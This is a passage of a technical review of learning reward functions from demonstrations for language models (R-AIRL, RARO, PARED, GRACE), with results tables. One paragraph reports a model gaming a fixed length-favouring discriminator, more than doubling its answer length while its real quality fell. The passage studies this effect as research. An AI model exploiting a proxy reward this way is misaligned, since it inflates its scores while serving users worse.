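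More fine-tuning can't settle this, because adding the same number to the model's raw scores for every possible next token changes V but not the probabilities, and so not the training objective. In practice even the totals are uncertain, because a typical dataset contains one answer to each prompt, and the probabilities of the other answers depend on how the network generalises.

Li and colleagues also prove that the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the policy. This proof assumes a strongly convex penalty on the reward, such as the sum of its squares. The result therefore doesn't cover the reward that fine-tuning learns, because the proof about fine-tuning assumes there is no such penalty.

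### Training on the extracted reward

If a model maximises this reward plus entropy, as the assumed expert does, the best policy is the fine-tuned model itself. Further training can improve the model only if it optimises something else. Li and colleagues drop the entropy term and subtract the log-probability under a copy of the model saved halfway through fine-tuning:

r̂(s, a) = log π_final(a | s) − log π_halfway(a | s).

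They subtract the halfway copy's log-probability because log-probabilities are never positive. Without the subtraction, every extra token would lower the total, and the model would learn to stop early. However, the subtraction is not potential shaping and can change which answer is best. The resulting reward reflects only what the model learned in the second half of fine-tuning, so a preference that the halfway copy had already fully learned adds no reward.

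According to a bound in the paper, the gain in true reward is at least the gain in r̂ minus 2H times the largest error on any token, where H is the maximum number of tokens. The experiments allowed answers of up to 1,024 tokens, so the multiplier is 2,048 and the bound is useful only if the errors are tiny.

The measured gains are better evidence. Li and colleagues fine-tuned four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on 100,000 demonstrations, then trained them on r̂ with the same prompts. GPT-4o judged the results on three sets of test prompts, and the models trained on r̂ won 55% to 67% of comparisons with the versions that had only been fine-tuned. Models trained on r̂ without the halfway copy won only 40% to 51%.

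Conventions can also affect training. Dividing the reward among tokens can make learning easier even when the data don't determine the division. In one comparison, models received the whole of r̂ at the end of the answer instead of token by token. This change is a form of potential shaping, so the best policy stays the same. The win rate fell by less than 6 points for three of the models, but for Mistral 7B it fell from 61% to 47% on one set of prompts.

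### Using the model's own answers as the rejected options

Unlike fine-tuning, adversarial methods compare the expert's answer with particular alternatives, which they take from the model itself. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) derives the basic step from the Boltzmann formula. To make the demonstrations more probable, the learner raises the reward of the expert's answers and lowers the reward of answers written by a model trained on the current reward. The learner approximates the formula's sum over all possible texts with a few samples from that model.

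The learner often trains a discriminator, a classifier that estimates the probability that an answer came from the expert. It then trains the model to write answers that the discriminator scores highly, collects new samples from the model and updates the discriminator. Zeng and colleagues point out that this method always treats the expert's answer as the preferred one, which is reasonable if the demonstrations are good.

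The discriminator's score depends on the model as well as the expert. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, give the formula for an ideal discriminator, which implies that its log-odds equal

log (probability that the expert writes the answer) − log (probability that the model writes it).

Suppose the model recommends route A 50% of the time, B 48% and C 2%. The log-odds are 0.52 for A, −2.44 for B and 1.74 for C. Route C, the long detour, gets the highest score even though the expert prefers A, because the model rarely suggests C. If the model starts recommending C too often, the next discriminator will correct this. Once the model matches the expert, every answer scores zero. The process can therefore produce a good model without producing a reward function that describes the expert.

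### Two methods for learning to reason

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) presents R-AIRL, which changes the discriminator's positive and negative examples. The positive examples are the expert's worked solutions and any of the model's solutions that reach the same final answer. The negative examples are the model's other solutions and copies of the expert's solutions with errors added. Because both groups contain text by the expert and the model, the discriminator can't separate them by authorship alone. It can score every token, every fifteenth token or only the last one.

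In RARO, the method in *Escaping the Verifier*, a critic sees one answer from the expert and one from the model and tries to pick the expert's. The same language model also serves as the critic, and it reasons before responding in either role. The critic can call a tie, which gives each side part of the reward. Without ties, a critic facing two equally good answers would have to guess, and the model would learn from noise. Removing ties lowered the smallest model's accuracy on the mathematics test from 41.3% to 38.6%, and having the critic judge answers one at a time lowered it to 36.9%.

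The table compares both methods with fine-tuning and with training on a checker that knows the correct answers.

| Task and model | Method | Fine-tuning | Learned reward | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | R-AIRL | 70% | 86% | 89% |
| Mixed academic questions, Llama3.1-8B | R-AIRL | 47% | 43% | 48% |
| Medical questions, Qwen3-4B | R-AIRL | 67% | 69% | 72% |
| Countdown number puzzles, Qwen2.5-1.5B | RARO | 41% | 54% | 58% |
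| Harder mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | RARO | 42% | 58% | 66% |

R-AIRL beat fine-tuning in seven of nine combinations of model and task. The gains in school mathematics were about 14 to 16 points, but the other gains were at most 2.5 points, roughly the size of the margins of error. Scoring every token was risky and in one case left the model with only 38% accuracy in school mathematics.

R-AIRL uses no separate checker, but its labels serve nearly the same purpose. If the expert's final answer is correct, checking whether the model's answer matches it is the same as marking the model's answer. RARO also did well at writing poetry, which has no answer key. Its largest model won 25% of comparisons with the expert's poems, compared with 6% after fine-tuning. GPT-5 was the judge, so these win rates partly reflect how GPT-5 rates poetry.

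### Does the reward measure quality or authorship?

A discriminator could succeed by recognising the expert's formatting or favourite phrases. Fanconi and colleagues tested this on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B. When the labels depended only on who wrote each solution, the trained model solved 31% of the school mathematics problems. Labelling solutions by their final answers raised that share to 56%. The correlation between reward and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.47, and then to 0.54 with the added errors. The full version also reduced the correlation between reward and format from 0.28 to 0.11. The discriminator trained on authorship alone learned little about correctness, and most of the improvement came from the extra information in the labels.

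Reranking is a stricter test, because all the answers being compared come from the same model. With 16 answers to each question, choosing the one with the highest R-AIRL reward was better than choosing at random in 26 of 27 settings. The largest gain, 17.4 points, was for the model that had fallen to 38%, but that model still ended below the fine-tuned model's 70%.

Cai and colleagues also used RARO's critic to choose among the model's own answers, which the critic compared in pairs in a knockout tournament. With 16 answers per question, the smallest model's accuracy in mathematics rose from 41% to 54%. The critic had trained on pairs that contained an expert answer, but no tournament pair did, so it must have learned something more general than how to recognize expert answers.

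The R-AIRL rewards also carried over to new tasks. Fanconi and colleagues used rewards learned on one dataset to choose among answers to questions from another, and accuracy improved in all 12 such combinations, by 1.9 to 13 points. A reward learned from medical reasoning even helped with school mathematics. This transfer is hard to explain if the rewards captured only the style of one group of experts. However, the discriminators started as pretrained language models, so they may have relied partly on information about good reasoning from pretraining.

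The evidence from locating errors is weaker than it looks. Fanconi and colleagues changed one number or operator in a correct solution and looked for the sharpest fall in reward. With the best discriminator that scored every token, this fall was within one token of the error 66% of the time, compared with about 12% by chance. But the discriminator had trained on errors of the same kinds, so the test shows only that it can find familiar kinds of mistakes. In one example of naturally occurring reasoning, the reward also fell at the first wrong step, but a single example can't show how often this happens.

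A single example provides similar support for the fine-tuning reward. Li and colleagues changed an overtime rate from 1.2 to 2.2 in a worked answer, and the reward fell at the wrong digit. They chose and edited this example by hand.

### Rewards that people can read

Wiliński and colleagues restrict the discriminator to eight features of an answer: helpfulness and harmlessness scores from another language model, the proportions of five topics, and length. Their method, PARED, combines these features, their squares and their pairwise products in a logistic formula with 44 weights that a designer can inspect.

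Despite the paper's title, the demonstrations came from GPT-5.1, which wrote separate answers for adults and children. The discriminator was much better at recognising this expert's answers than at choosing better answers from another model. In random pairs with one answer from each model, it scored the GPT-5.1 answer higher 83% of the time for adults and 91% for children. But when it chose the best of 16 answers from the other model, its choice beat a random one in only 58% of comparisons. The lack of variety among the 16 answers may explain part of this gap.

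PARED was more useful for training. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared each trained model with the original Qwen2.5-3B on 800 test cases. With 4,000 demonstrations, the fine-tuned model won 79% of the comparisons that weren't ties, and PARED raised this to 86%. Training the fine-tuned model to maximise the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores instead lowered its win rate to 74%, which suggests that the demonstrations supplied useful information about how to weigh the features. With Gemma 3-4B, however, maximising the average score gave a higher win rate (76%) than PARED (62%).

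The same study shows what can happen if a designer treats the first discriminator as a permanent measure of the expert's values. That discriminator gave longer answers a higher reward, and when Wiliński and colleagues kept it fixed, the fine-tuned model's average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged 532. If interactions with other features are ignored, that increase multiplies the discriminator's odds of "expert" for adult answers by about ten. The discriminator came to rate the model's answers above the expert's in more than 90% of pairs, and the win rate fell to 58%.

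Length had helped distinguish the expert's answers from the model's early ones, but the expert did not want answers to be as long as possible. Updating the discriminator during training kept answers near 650 tokens. It also left the discriminator close to chance at telling the model's answers from the expert's, so the final reward contained little information about what made the expert's answers good.

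GRACE, from Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), writes the whole reward as Python code so that people can read it. A language model proposes programs that should score the expert's states above others and revises them based on their errors, and GRACE keeps the best versions for the next round. Sapora and colleagues tested GRACE on mazes, simulated robots and an Android clock app, not on written answers. In a test combining many maze tasks, agents trained on its rewards succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 95% for the true reward and 31% for a standard adversarial method. GRACE used eight demonstrations per task, while the adversarial method used 2,000.

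Readable code can still be a poor reward for training. In a task that required opening two doors, an early program identified success correctly but gave so little guidance that the agent got stuck. The language model had to revise the program to reward progress along the way. GRACE also struggled with a simulated humanoid, whose state is a long list of numbers. To score written answers, a program would need a way to measure qualities such as helpfulness, and PARED uses another language model to do this.
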